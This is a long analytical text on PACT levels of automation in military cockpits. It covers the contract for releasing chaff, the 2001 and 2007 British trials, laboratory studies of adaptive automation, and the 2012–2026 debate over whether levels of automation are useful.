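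The manager has five grades of message for getting the pilot's attention, ranging from background information, through hints and firmer directions, to messages that the pilot can hardly ignore. It can deliver them on the helmet display, on the panel or by voice, with the sound coming from a particular direction. A change of level could therefore be much harder to miss than the silent warning light on the Aeroflot A310. However, too many compelling messages would make each one easier to miss, and an attack is likely to produce several at once.

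### The contract for releasing chaff

The team's demonstration display includes the contract for releasing chaff, which defaults to PACT 5. Beside the default, the display has separate spaces for permitted increases and decreases. No increase is possible from PACT 5, and the permitted decreases are to PACT 4, PACT 2 and PACT 0. Taylor and colleagues give a chaff supply below 30 per cent as an example of what could trigger a decrease. The pilot can call up the details of the triggers.

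PACT 4 lets the pilot save chaff for a more dangerous moment and still protects a pilot too busy to answer. PACT 2 and PACT 0 conserve chaff more strictly but leave an inattentive pilot without it.

The contract bars PACT 3 and PACT 1, but it is hard to see why. At PACT 3 the pilot would only need to say yes, which is less work than releasing the chaff by hand at PACT 2, and doing nothing has the same result at both levels. One possible reason is that the remaining levels are easier to tell apart. Without PACT 3, a pilot who hears about an imminent release knows that it will happen without an answer. Taylor and colleagues may also have chosen the numbers only to show that a contract can skip levels.

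A supply below 30 per cent cannot by itself determine which of the three lower levels applies. An engineer would need further conditions, for example:

- With 30 per cent or more remaining, use PACT 5.
- With less than 30 per cent remaining, use PACT 4.
- With less than 10 per cent remaining, use PACT 2.
- If the dispenser's sensor fails, use PACT 0.

The last three thresholds and conditions in such a list would need checking against each other, and only the 30 per cent figure comes from the published example. The contract also has to specify whether a task can move between the lower levels or only down from the default, because this determines how many changes an engineer would have to produce evidence for. Six levels allow 6 × 5 = 30 changes. The four levels in the chaff contract allow at most 4 × 3 = 12, or three if the task can only move down from its default.

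Even so, the contract is much more specific than a statement that chaff release is "automatic" or "level 7", so a reviewer can test it. With the supply at 29 per cent, the assistant must not still be at PACT 5, if that is what the pilot and the system agreed, and no rule should ever put it at PACT 3.

### The demonstration of 23 March 2001

DERA showed the system to the Ministry of Defence at Farnborough on 23 March 2001, in the final demonstration of its project on automated decision support. The scenario required the pilot to respond to unexpected missile threats and then find a new route. The team wanted it to be difficult enough to defeat a pilot without adaptive aid or decision support. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a fast-jet test pilot at DERA Boscombe Down, repeatedly flew it successfully.

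This is good evidence that the parts could work together, but weak evidence that PACT improves performance. The assistant could follow the mission, apply different PACT levels to several tasks and change a level during an attack while a qualified pilot flew the simulated aircraft. However, Taylor and colleagues report no controlled comparison. They give no results for O'Dell flying the scenario without the assistant or for other pilots, and no measurements of workload or error. The scenario was designed to defeat an unaided pilot, but they do not report that anyone tried to fly it unaided.

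Test pilots are also unusual users because they have practice in assessing unfamiliar systems, and any pilot who repeats a scenario learns when the missiles will come. A comparison that isolated the effect of PACT would need several operational pilots and unfamiliar versions of the scenario. Each pilot would fly with fixed levels, with levels that only the pilot could change, and with levels that also changed by rule. If the assistant's tactical advice stayed the same throughout, any difference would come from the way the levels changed. Comparing flights with and without the assistant would mix the benefit of PACT with the benefit of good advice.

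The team did study some parts of the system separately. In 2001, Taylor and a colleague, Dru-Drury, published work on how the reliability and prominence of aiding information affect how people assess a situation on a map. That work is relevant to how the manager should present a message, but it doesn't show whether six levels are better than three or whether pilots benefit from contracts. Researchers later tried PACT with uncrewed aircraft.

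The 2001 demonstration did not cover everything that Taylor and colleagues propose. Their paper adds a disoriented pilot to the demonstrated scenario and works through the assistant's responses step by step, but only on paper, and the knowledge base for these countermeasures was still incomplete. They conclude that the countermeasures would follow "provably correct pilot agreed plans", but the paper contains no such proof. A contract written as explicit rules might well be easier to prove correct than most cockpit software, but the proof would cover only whether the system follows the rules. The rules a squadron agreed on could still be bad.

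### PACT and the three tests

PACT allows different tasks to have different levels at the same time. The pilot sets the level for each task, and the display shows it. Like the Sheridan scales, PACT doesn't specify how finely to divide a mission into tasks. But the pilot and the system must use the same division, so it has to be decided before takeoff.

A PACT level does not separate the four functions of the 2000 model. At PACT 2 for evasion, the pilot decides whether to turn, but the level does not specify how the assistant selects the threats on the display. A pilot who is shown only half the threats has less choice than the level suggests. Dudfield raised a related concern in FlightGlobal, asking how pilots can trust what a display shows if they have limited access to the raw data. A designer can address this by treating threat filtering as a separate task with its own level, but PACT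 does not require this.

PACT goes furthest beyond the earlier scales in how it handles changes of level during flight. A contract records the level before the change, the possible levels after it and the circumstances that cause it. It covers the handover itself less completely. If the level drops from PACT 4 to PACT 2 partway through a turn, the published contract does not specify how the assistant gives back the controls or how long it waits for the pilot to take them. SUPERMAN's designers had already met the first of these problems.

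PACT also passes the third test, since a contract specifies what may trigger a change and which levels are barred. But it omits the condition for returning to the default and the order of precedence between rules, and both matter in practice. The chaff contract may not need a return condition, because chaff cannot be replenished in flight, but a rule triggered by an overloaded pilot does. Precedence matters because low supplies are a reason to reduce the automation of chaff release, while an overloaded pilot is a reason to increase it, and both can occur at the same time. Taylor and colleagues don't say which rule should take precedence, although a pilot who thought of the case could agree on an answer beforehand.

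A PACT contract is therefore a better starting point for a specification than either of Sheridan's lists, because a reviewer can see when an entry is missing. It would be better still if it required entries for the return condition and the order of precedence.

### When the assistant misreads the pilot

A pilot's mental overload is harder to measure than the supply of chaff. Any rule that raises the level because the pilot is stressed or inattentive depends on the Cognition Monitor being right. If the monitor mistakes concentration for confusion, the assistant may start acting unless the pilot objects, while the pilot is thinking carefully. If it misses an overload, the pilot keeps work that the contract would have moved to the assistant.

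Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently reliable monitoring of pilots still had to be developed, and their analysis of disorientation shows why. The most dangerous disorientation is the kind the pilot doesn't notice. Such a pilot may have a normal heart rate, speak normally and produce the brain activity of a relaxed person, which leaves the monitor very little to detect. The signals become strong when the pilot realises that something is wrong, but by then a warning is less valuable.

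Small error rates also matter when judgements are frequent. A hypothetical monitor that makes a judgement every ten seconds and wrongly detects an overload once in a thousand judgements would raise a false alarm about once every 2.8 hours of flying. That may be tolerable if the result is unwanted advice, but much less so if the assistant starts a turn. Taylor and colleagues publish no error rates from which to calculate the real figure.

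The manager takes the reasonable precaution of checking the pilot's physiology against the behaviour of the aircraft and the progress of the plan. An unaware pilot may look relaxed while the aircraft drifts towards the ground, and that discrepancy is a sign of trouble. However, the sources are not fully independent, because the Cognition Monitor uses aircraft data to interpret its other measurements. A faulty altitude reading could therefore cause errors in two modules at once and make their agreement look like confirmation.

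The rest of their answer is that the pilot has agreed to the rules and can query or override a change. The agreed rules seem to offer more protection than the override. To override a change, the pilot needs spare attention, which an overloaded pilot lacks, and must recognise that the assistant is wrong, which a disoriented pilot may be unable to do. The rules work without the pilot's attention, because the monitor can only move a task to a level that the contract allows, however inaccurate its assessment of the pilot. If the contract keeps evasive turns at PACT 3 or below, a false alarm cannot cause the assistant to turn the aircraft without approval.

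Taylor and colleagues are also cautious about how far such rules should go. If a pilot is disoriented but can still act, they generally prefer help that keeps the pilot involved to an automatic takeover, partly because pilots may be slow to resume control afterwards. Even if the pilot cannot recover, the researchers' plan automatically raises the level no higher than PACT 4, which preserves the pilot's veto. An unconscious pilot cannot use the veto, so PACT 4 then works like PACT 5 after a short delay, but a pilot whom the monitor has wrongly judged incapacitated can still stop the recovery.

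Designers could avoid much of the problem by leaving out the monitor. Aviation Today reports the argument that automation triggered by the pilot would at least not intrude at the wrong moment. It also describes a cheaper kind of monitoring, in which software compares the pilot's speed on a set of tasks with the best possible rate and needs no sensors on the brain or heart. This would be simpler and more reliable, though slow work can have causes other than overload, and the research reviewed in *Teaming with Technology* suggests that opaque switching based on performance can erode trust. PACT can work with or without a monitor. A squadron that distrusted all such estimates could write contracts triggered only by the pilot's commands and by things the aircraft can measure directly, such as fuel, altitude and remaining chaff, but it would lose the ability to help a pilot who is too overloaded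 to ask.

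## Trials and experiments with shifting authority

Taylor and colleagues showed in 2001 that a pilot could fly a demanding scenario with PACT, but they did not measure how much it helped. British researchers later tried similar ideas in flight, with a fast-jet pilot directing uncrewed aircraft. Evidence on how shifting authority affects people comes mostly from laboratory tasks much simpler than combat.

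### Directing uncrewed aircraft from a fast jet

The British government broke up DERA in 2001, and much of its research passed to a new company, QinetiQ. In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, QinetiQ researcher White (2001) argued that uncrewed combat aircraft would need a "variable autonomy command interface". White expected both political constraints and the machine's intelligence to determine how an operator and an aircraft share decisions. The paper cites Taylor's work on PACT, so QinetiQ's researchers knew of the scheme from the start.

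By 2006 QinetiQ was flying an interface that let an operator vary the authority given to uncrewed aircraft. It was tested in a BAC 1-11, a former airliner that QinetiQ's engineers had modified to behave like an uncrewed aircraft, with a crew on the flight deck to monitor safety. Jon Platts, who led the research, told a conference that the operator could make each aircraft request approval before every action (FlightGlobal, 2006). At the other extreme, the aircraft could select its own targets and plan how to attack them, leaving the operator only the final decision to release weapons. Platts expected the decisions reserved for a person to change with the mission, the campaign and possibly the day.

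FlightGlobal does not mention PACT, but the PACT levels fit the two extreme settings fairly well. In the strictest setting, every task is at PACT 3, since the aircraft acts only with approval. In the freest setting, weapons release stays at PACT 3, while target selection rises to PACT 4 or PACT 5, depending on whether the operator is warned and has time to object.

Controlling an uncrewed aircraft from a distance causes two problems that PACT's designers did not have in a single cockpit. First, PACT 0 provides no information about a task because a pilot in the cockpit can see how it is going, but a pilot 20 kilometres away cannot. Second, a veto depends on the data link. If the link fails, a task at PACT 3 stops because the pilot cannot approve it, while a task at PACT 4 goes ahead because the pilot cannot object. A contract for an uncrewed aircraft therefore needs a rule for a lost link,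 most obviously one that lowers any dangerous task from PACT 4 to PACT 3.

A pilot controlling four aircraft with five tasks each would also have 20 levels to manage. QinetiQ put software agents between the operator and the aircraft so that all of them would interpret the operator's decisions consistently. One policy for the whole group would reduce the 20 levels to five, but it would treat all four aircraft alike.

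The main flight trial took place at Boscombe Down in late March 2007 (New Atlas, *Military fast jet pilot directs multiple UAVs*, 2007). Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial of possible future force package* names one pilot, RAF test pilot Squadron Leader Andy Blythe. From a modified Tornado fighter, he directed the BAC 1-11 and three simulated aircraft in a search for simulated moving ground targets. He prioritised the targets and authorised the attacks, while the four aircraft organised themselves between his commands.

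According to The Engineer's *Flight plan*, Blythe saw all four as separate aircraft on his screens and did not know which one was real. He could tell them to search an area and report anything of interest, or to photograph a possible target. The pilot gives these orders and the machine decides how to carry them out. PACT has no obvious level for such an order, because at PACT 3 the computer first advises an action and the pilot then authorises it. The order fits more easily on the 1978 scale, at level 1.

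David Walker, the team's technical leader, told The Engineer that the team was particularly interested in how controlling the other aircraft affected the Tornado pilot's workload. Blythe said it was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod". He had done both, so his opinion is informed, but neither magazine reports a workload score, an error count or a comparison with a flight in which he had only the Tornado to manage. The magazines also don't report any change of autonomy level during an attack. QinetiQ had earlier planned to put the control station in the Tornado's rear cockpit, and neither magazine identifies a second person on board, so it is unclear how much of the flying Blythe did while directing the attack.

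The trial is therefore good evidence that one pilot can keep control of weapons release while delegating the search, in a real aircraft with a real data link. It adds little to the 2001 demonstration on whether authority can safely move between pilot and machine during an attack.

Harris (2023), in *Single Pilot Airline Operations*, judges that the Cognitive Cockpit and two similar cockpit assistants had limited success, largely because of the computers available in the 1990s. If he is right, their record is weak evidence for or against PACT contracts, which need hardly any computing power. The systems needed much more to assess the situation and the pilot. A slightly later project, the Cognitive Adaptive Man-Machine Interface, made more use of artificial intelligence. Its software could defer a minor task, automate it or remove clutter from a display, but it did not control the aircraft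 directly.

Interest has returned because air forces now plan to send crewed fighters into combat with uncrewed escorts. Ernst and colleagues expect planning and managing the escorts' tasks to become one of the pilot's main functions, and traditional flying tasks to matter less. *Crewed and uncrewed aircraft come together for synthetic demonstration* (BAE Systems, September 2025) describes simulated trials with QinetiQ in which a Typhoon fighter operated with a swarm of Banshee drones and a small heavy-lift drone. The companies tested the data links, the interface and "goal-based autonomy". Janes reported that real-world tests would follow in 2026. Trials with these aims can show that the equipment and software work together, but not which tasks a pilot should delegate.

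### What more automation does to the operator

Someone who does a task by hand keeps track of it with little effort. If the assistant has been releasing chaff and the dispenser jams, the pilot has to find out what happened before responding. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It suggests a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails.

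In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people then worked at various levels in a simulation in which the automation failed several times.

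The benefits and costs depended on which function the computer had:

- Automating implementation gave the largest improvement in performance, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people who had not been implementing the task themselves recovered less well.
- Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly.
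- When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone.

The result for implementation shows the trade-off clearly. It is a reason to prefer PACT 2 to PACT 4 for a task that the pilot may have to take back quickly, such as flying an evasive turn. The argument is weaker for releasing flares, because if the dispenser fails, the pilot can't release them by hand, however well informed they are.

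The third result is a warning that re-routing may take longer when the assistant adds its own routes to a list the pilot is drawing up than when the pilot either works out a route alone or judges a single proposal. Adding to the list leaves the pilot with the most choice, but the pilot then has to think of routes, read the computer's and compare them all. PACT does not distinguish between these three ways of generating options.

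Fifteen years later, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and helped select actions.

The pooled results place the main risk at the step from analysis to selection, whereas Endsley and Kaber's experiment places it at the loss of manual work. If the pooled results are right, PACT 2 already carries that risk, because an assistant that recommends jamming a radar has done some of the selecting. PACT 2 is fairly safe if the main harm comes from losing manual work, since the pilot still operates the jammer. Endsley and Kaber also found that awareness improved when the computer selected the options, while the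 pooled results show it getting worse as automation increases.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in how people used the effort they saved. Someone who no longer has to choose between options can look at the rest of the display or stop paying attention. Which happens probably depends on how much else they have to do and how often the automation fails. A combat pilot has plenty else to do, so an assistant that selects countermeasures might improve the pilot's awareness of the battle as a whole while reducing awareness of the countermeasures. A single score for situation awareness would hide that difference, so a useful experiment would ask pilots about each task separately.

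The trade-off may also be weaker among professionals. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they had not found it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Trained operators may have learned to keep checking a system that novices would trust, or the many other factors in a realistic simulator may have hidden a moderate effect. Fast-jet pilots are trained professionals too, but an incoming missile leaves them much less time for checking than most events in a power station.

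### Changing the level during a task

A fixed level of autonomy forces the designer to choose between keeping people aware and reducing their workload. Changing levels might avoid this by giving people enough manual work to stay aware and enough help to cope with busy periods. Kaber and Endsley examined this approach in an experiment published in 2004, in which control alternated between the person and the automation while the person also monitored a gauge.

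The level of automation mainly affected people's performance on the main task and their awareness of it. People performed best at low levels, while intermediate levels improved their awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The proportion of time under automation mattered more for workload and for the gauge. The longer the automation had control, the more attention people had to spare. For a combat assistant, this suggests that a contract's triggers may affect the pilot's workload as much as its levels do, since the triggers determine how long each level lasts. However, PACT would change levels in response to the pilot's workload, and this experiment did not respond to its participants' workload, so it could not show the benefit of giving help when it is needed.

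Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested that benefit in 2007. Participants controlled simulated uncrewed aircraft while a neural network estimated their workload from physiological signals, much as the Cognition Monitor was meant to do. The system provided help when the network detected high workload. Performance improved significantly compared with no help, and also improved compared with help given at random times. The random condition makes the experiment convincing because, without it, the whole improvement might have come from the help itself, in which case a timer would have worked as well as sensors on the head and chest.

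Performance improved more when Wilson and Russell set the threshold for each person individually than when they used a group average. A squadron could set a threshold for each pilot too, but its monitor would also have to work on another day, during hard turns, and when the pilot was frightened or short of sleep. All of these change heart rate and other signals even when the number of tasks stays the same. The experiment shows that the principle can work, but not how often a monitor would be wrong in a combat aircraft.

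### Who should trigger the change

Having pilots change the level of autonomy themselves adds to their work, and Nathan Bailey, Mark Scerbo and colleagues studied the effects of this in 2006. In one experiment, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control according to participants' brain activity. In another, participants switched it themselves. Those who did their own switching reported more workload, did worse at managing resources, one of their other tasks, and were less aware of the instrument settings.

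These results favour authority changes made by the system, but the evidence is weaker than a single randomised experiment would have provided because the comparison is between two experiments. Participants also had to do the switching as a separate task. Part of that burden comes from the interface, since a pilot who can say "take the chaff" has less to do than one who must find a page on a touch screen.

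A 2012 experiment by Juergen Sauer and colleagues had a less favourable result for automatic changes in the level of automation. They divided 36 people among three versions of an automated process-control system. In the first, people chose the level themselves. In the second, events in the process changed it, and in the third, the system changed it according to how well the person was performing. After several hours of work, some of it in loud noise, no group performed clearly better than the others. People who chose their own level managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

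The last arrangement was probably unpleasant because the system changed in response to a person's slipping performance, which gave them something else to deal with. An outside event is easier to understand as a trigger because the person can see it too. This fits the findings in *Teaming with Technology* about opaque switching, and it favours PACT triggers such as a missile launch or a low supply of chaff over triggers based on the pilot's performance.

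The two comparisons agree less on whether the person or the system should control changes in authority. Switching triggered by brain signals did better than manual switching in Bailey's experiments, but switching triggered by events or performance was not clearly better than manual switching in Sauer's. The experiments used different tasks, triggers and interfaces, so there is no reason to expect a single answer for every cockpit.

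A designer can also treat a change of authority as a task with its own level. Raising chaff release to PACT 5 might need the pilot's consent, or be subject to a veto. Under a PACT contract the pilot can only override the change afterwards. That suits an emergency, but consent might be better for a change that could wait ten seconds, because a pilot who has just agreed to a change is more likely to know about it. None of the experiments described here compared these ways of making the same change.

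### Losing track of who is flying

Each time the level of autonomy changes, the pilot may be wrong about which level is active. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods watched airline pilots use a flight management system in a simulator. The pilots used the system in their daily work, but most of their difficulties came from not knowing which mode was active or from gaps in their understanding of how the modes interact.

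The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in July 2013 shows how a pilot can take over control from the automation without realising it. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that began to climb towards a higher altitude set earlier, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This combination put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controlled the speed. The aircraft slowed until it struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilot had unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control and that the crew had not monitored the speed adequately. It also cited the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor.

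In PACT's terms, the pilot unintentionally dropped speed control from PACT 5 to PACT 0. Allowing only the pilot to make such changes would not have prevented this. The crew lacked a direct connection between the action and the change, because moving a lever altered who controlled the speed and the only signs were a small change on the display and, later, the falling speed. The captain's son on the Aeroflot A310 had triggered a change in a similar way, through an action that looked like flying rather than choosing a mode.

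A PACT contract could offer some protection by barring speed control from dropping straight to PACT 0 below a certain altitude, or by requiring the pilot to confirm the drop. But an autothrottle's modes work the same way on every flight, while a squadron can rewrite a contract for each mission, which adds another source of confusion. A pilot who flew with chaff at PACT 5 on Monday and at PACT 3 on Tuesday may wait, under attack, for the system to release chaff when it now needs the pilot's approval. Platts's suggestion that reserved decisions might change from day to day carries the same risk. Keeping the defaults stable and changing only a few tasks per mission would reduce this risk but make contracts somewhat less flexible.

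### How much a small simulator study can show

Researchers testing combat assistants have few fast-jet pilots and little simulator time, so they often have each participant work under every condition, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Even so, by the usual statistical standards, a study with ten participants has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is large. Sauer's experiment used separate groups, with 12 people in each if they were equal in size, and at that size the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations. His finding that no version performed clearly better therefore does not rule out differences that would matter in combat.

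Rare errors are harder still to study. If 12 pilots each experience one change of level and all of them notice it, the true rate of missed changes could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that pilots miss fewer than one change in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 independent trials with no misses. Having a few pilots repeat the scenario hundreds of times would not provide independent trials, because each pilot learns what to look for.

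Failures are also hard to study realistically, because an experimenter with two hours of simulator time has to make the automation fail in that time, and probably more than once. Participants soon expect failures and watch for them, whereas a pilot whose assistant has worked for 200 flights does not. Only the first failure really surprises participants, so each person provides one good measurement of how people respond to an unexpected failure. Ground simulators also lack sustained acceleration and real danger. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how badly people recover from failures of reliable automation.

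Small studies are much better at finding faults in a design. If a quarter of all pilots would misread "Direct Support" as an offer that needs their approval, a test with 12 pilots has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one who does. The designers could change the name and test it again within a week, without first estimating how common the mistake is.

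## The dispute over levels, 2012 to 2026

Researchers who compare levels of automation in experiments assume that it is sensible to compare levels. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force of retired officers, technologists and academics told the US Department of Defense to stop using them. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers.

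The task force's main complaint was that the armed services had turned lists of levels into development plans, with each level as a milestone. A programme run this way can add the functions needed for the next level without anyone asking whether the operator can see what those functions are doing, or who will handle the cases they can't. The services then need extra people to make up for these omissions. The task force found that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by uncrewed aircraft, but it attributed this to demand beyond what the system was designed for, so the figure is poor evidence against levels.

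It read Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given moment. It did not blame him for how later readers understood them, which was that a whole vehicle operates at one level and that each level is harder to build than the one below.

Designers were to examine, instead of levels, which decisions belong to the vehicle operator, the section leader and the mission commander, how the division of work changes from take-off to landing, and what each gain makes worse elsewhere. For example, a planner that produces the best route in expected conditions may adapt badly to unexpected ones. The framework is useful for managing a programme, but it has no terms to distinguish consent from veto, so an engineer who adopted it would have to reinvent both to write a requirement for releasing chaff.

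The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the dispute in 2018. David Kaber, who with Endsley had run some of the best-known experiments on levels, wrote the opening article, and other human factors researchers replied. The critics had four main objections.

### One number hides differences between tasks

The Defense Science Board pointed out that a machine performs several functions at once, and a person may need to approve some while delegating others. The pilot does this with jamming and chaff in the British missile scenario.

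*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber, quotes a 2013 report on several airlines that had defined cockpit automation as a simple ladder of levels. The airlines found in service that pilots select the autopilot, autothrottle and other features independently, in combinations that do not form a ladder. They revised their policies so that pilots could choose whichever combination suited the situation.

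In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration counts the distinctions that a scale of levels leaves out. He starts from three driving functions in the SAE scale for cars: steering, speed control and responding to events. Each has a normal and a fallback mode, may include checking that conditions are suitable, and involves both deciding and acting. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 functional states for six levels to cover, before considering how people and machines might divide them. Kaliardos reports that specialists approving an aircraft design do not use automation categories, because categories hide details that they need.

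This objection is decisive against a single label for a combat assistant, but much weaker against a scheme that gives each task its own level. The board itself argues that each function can have its own division of work between person and computer, which points towards such a scheme.

The difficulty can still recur inside a task. Christopher Miller's reply, summarised on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page, uses an e-mail filter as a counterexample. He argues that a single level misrepresents the filter, and that separate levels for each information-processing stage of its components do too. A filter might delete some messages unseen, move others to a junk folder and leave the rest alone. Chaff release could be just as mixed if the assistant acted alone against missiles but asked first about search radars. The practical remedy is to split a task until the assistant has the same permission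 throughout each part. This gives the pilot more tasks to remember, so designers should split a task only where the permission differs.

### Levels divide work that people and machines share

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the board's case and added their own reasons. They object to the idea that a machine can take over a piece of work and leave everything else unchanged, because automating a subtask creates new work in coordinating people and machines. Someone has to follow what the machine is doing, tell it when the goal changes and notice when it can't handle a situation. They argue that levels describe how to separate duties, while many of the hard design problems concern teamwork.

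Air traffic controllers have made a similar case. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from their international federation, IFATCA, contrasts substitution, where a machine function replaces a human one, with amplification, where designers use human and machine to strengthen each other. A scale that runs from "the human does it" to "the computer does it" fits substitution much better than amplification.

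Suppose the assistant is planning a route around a newly detected radar. It has an estimate of the radar's likely range, while the pilot knows that another aircraft in the formation is short of fuel. A good route depends on both facts, so the pilot and assistant may have to pass a draft back and forth. PACT 3 requires the pilot to authorise the route before the assistant flies it, but does not specify how they develop it together.

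Assigning levels task by task does not answer this objection and may make the problem worse, because each boundary between tasks adds a point where the pilot and the assistant must keep each other informed. This matters less for a chaff release, which involves hardly any joint work, than for re-routing, which is mostly joint work. However closely the pilot and the assistant cooperate on a route, somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft may turn onto it without the pilot's approval. A level can record that decision, but the designers have to describe the cooperation separately.

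### A level is a snapshot

The board also objected that the best division of work changes during a mission, as new targets appear, the weather worsens or equipment fails. Neelam Naikar made a related point in the journal debate. Kaber (2019) summarises this point in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*: a level describes who does each task, but a designer also needs to know who is able to do it. If a pilot and an assistant can both plan a route, for example, the current level does not show that either could do it.

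Mica Endsley's answer is that levels need not be fixed. Her chart in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* lists functions such as guidance and targeting separately and notes that the level for a given task can shift over time. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had anticipated this answer in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), observing that adaptive automation and adjustable autonomy still rely on levels to decide who gets which task. They are right, but their point is about shared work and does not show that a scheme with levels must be static.

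The objection clearly applies to a single fixed label, and to a list of task levels with no rules for changing them. It largely does not apply to a PACT contract, which records the permitted changes and their triggers. The contract comes closer to Naikar's "who can do what", but it covers only what is permitted, not what each party is able to do. If the route planner's map is out of date, for example, the contract may still permit a level at which the planner is no longer fit to work.

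### A higher level does not mean a more capable machine

Bradshaw and colleagues divide "autonomy" into self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. People tend to conflate the two. They may trust a machine too much if it has a lot of freedom but little ability. They may also rely too little on a capable machine, and Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example. The rovers could do more for themselves than NASA allowed, but a mistake would have had such serious consequences that a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. Even a machine with plenty of both properties can cause trouble if the people working with it don't understand what it is doing.

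A sophisticated cockpit assistant may well have a lower level than a simple one. A simple circuit that fires flares whenever the missile warning sounds is at PACT 5, while a route planner that weighs fuel, terrain and a dozen radars may stay at PACT 2 for its whole service life. When a manufacturer advertises a "level 5 assistant", the level describes what the assistant is permitted to do and doesn't measure its quality.

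The same confusion now appears with software agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks for a user. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argued that autonomy need not rise with capability, because developers can give an agent more or less autonomy while its abilities and surroundings stay the same. The essay uses five levels and treats them as a design decision, much as PACT does. This answers the board's complaint about roadmaps while keeping the levels.

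People can still read the numbers as marks for ability when each task has its own level, so the warning applies to PACT as much as to a system-wide label. But the warning is an objection to misreading levels, not to having them. It also suggests adding evidence to the contract that the machine is good enough for the highest level allowed. If engineers have tested automatic turns only above 5,000 feet, the contract might allow PACT 4 there and nothing above PACT 2 lower down.

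### What levels are good for

Kaber defended levels partly on practical grounds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he called them "handy" and argued that researchers should not discard them before they had a replacement. He wanted more detailed levels, with descriptions of how each affects performance, workload and situation awareness. Christopher Wickens also thought the approach worth repairing, and argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

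Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that levels predict much in complex work. They reviewed the 18 experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues had pooled and found that only four had used participants other than students. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of the four, got worse in another and was unrelated to it in the other two. In their own simulator study, licensed nuclear operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased, the reverse of the pooled result.

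This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the pooled results to fast-jet pilots. It is weaker evidence that levels have no effect on professionals, because the four studies involved very different jobs.

Others doubted that more refined levels would help. Miller argued that researchers need better models of how people and automation interact before they can design a good set of levels, because without them they cannot know which details a level may safely leave out. Sheridan went further. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

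Practitioners have also tried levels and given up on them. In 2014 Jamieson attended a workshop where a software architect for oil drilling said his technical group had spent five or six meetings on the 1978 scale and on Endsley and Kaber's. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

The critics and defenders mostly argued about whether a designer who picks level 5 can predict from that choice how much workload it will save and how well people will recover from a failure. Levels have been poor predictors of both. But a level can also serve as a permission, which engineers can turn into a requirement and test even if nobody can predict its effect on workload.

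The difference between a scientific theory and a specification matters when each task or function has its own level. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that using several scales, and changing levels with the circumstances, would produce descriptions of each unique situation instead of general predictions. That would be a serious fault in a theory, but readers of the specification for one combat assistant need those descriptions.

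### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich used their contribution to the special issue, *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, to propose a different starting point. Their method, interdependence analysis, begins with how the members of a team depend on one another and leaves the question of who does what until later. It is part of a broader approach they call coactive design, and it works roughly as follows:

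1. Break the job into tasks, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each requires.
2. For each task, consider every arrangement in which one member performs it and the others support that member.
3. Rate the performer. It may be able to do the task reliably alone, do it with some risk of failure, contribute but need help, or be unable to do it.
4. Rate each supporter. Its help may make the work more efficient, make it more reliable or be essential, or it may have no help to give.
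5. Work out what each member must be able to observe about the others, predict about them and direct them to do.

For the route around the new radar, the result might look like this:

| Task | Who can do it | Who can support whom | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route around a newly detected radar | The assistant, unless its threat data are out of date; the pilot, but slowly | The pilot can correct the assistant's data; the assistant can check the pilot's route for fuel and radar cover | The pilot sees the threats and fuel figures behind the route; the assistant detects the pilot's changes | The pilot knows when a route will be ready; the assistant can estimate whether the pilot still intends to attack the target | The pilot can move a waypoint or forbid an area; the assistant can ask for a decision |

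Most of the entries on the right lead directly to requirements. If the pilot is to correct the threat data, the display must show which radars the assistant has counted, and the pilot needs a way to delete one that no longer exists. The label "PACT 2" implies neither requirement. The row also shows that the assistant can either propose a route or check the pilot's, which the level does not distinguish because both are advice.

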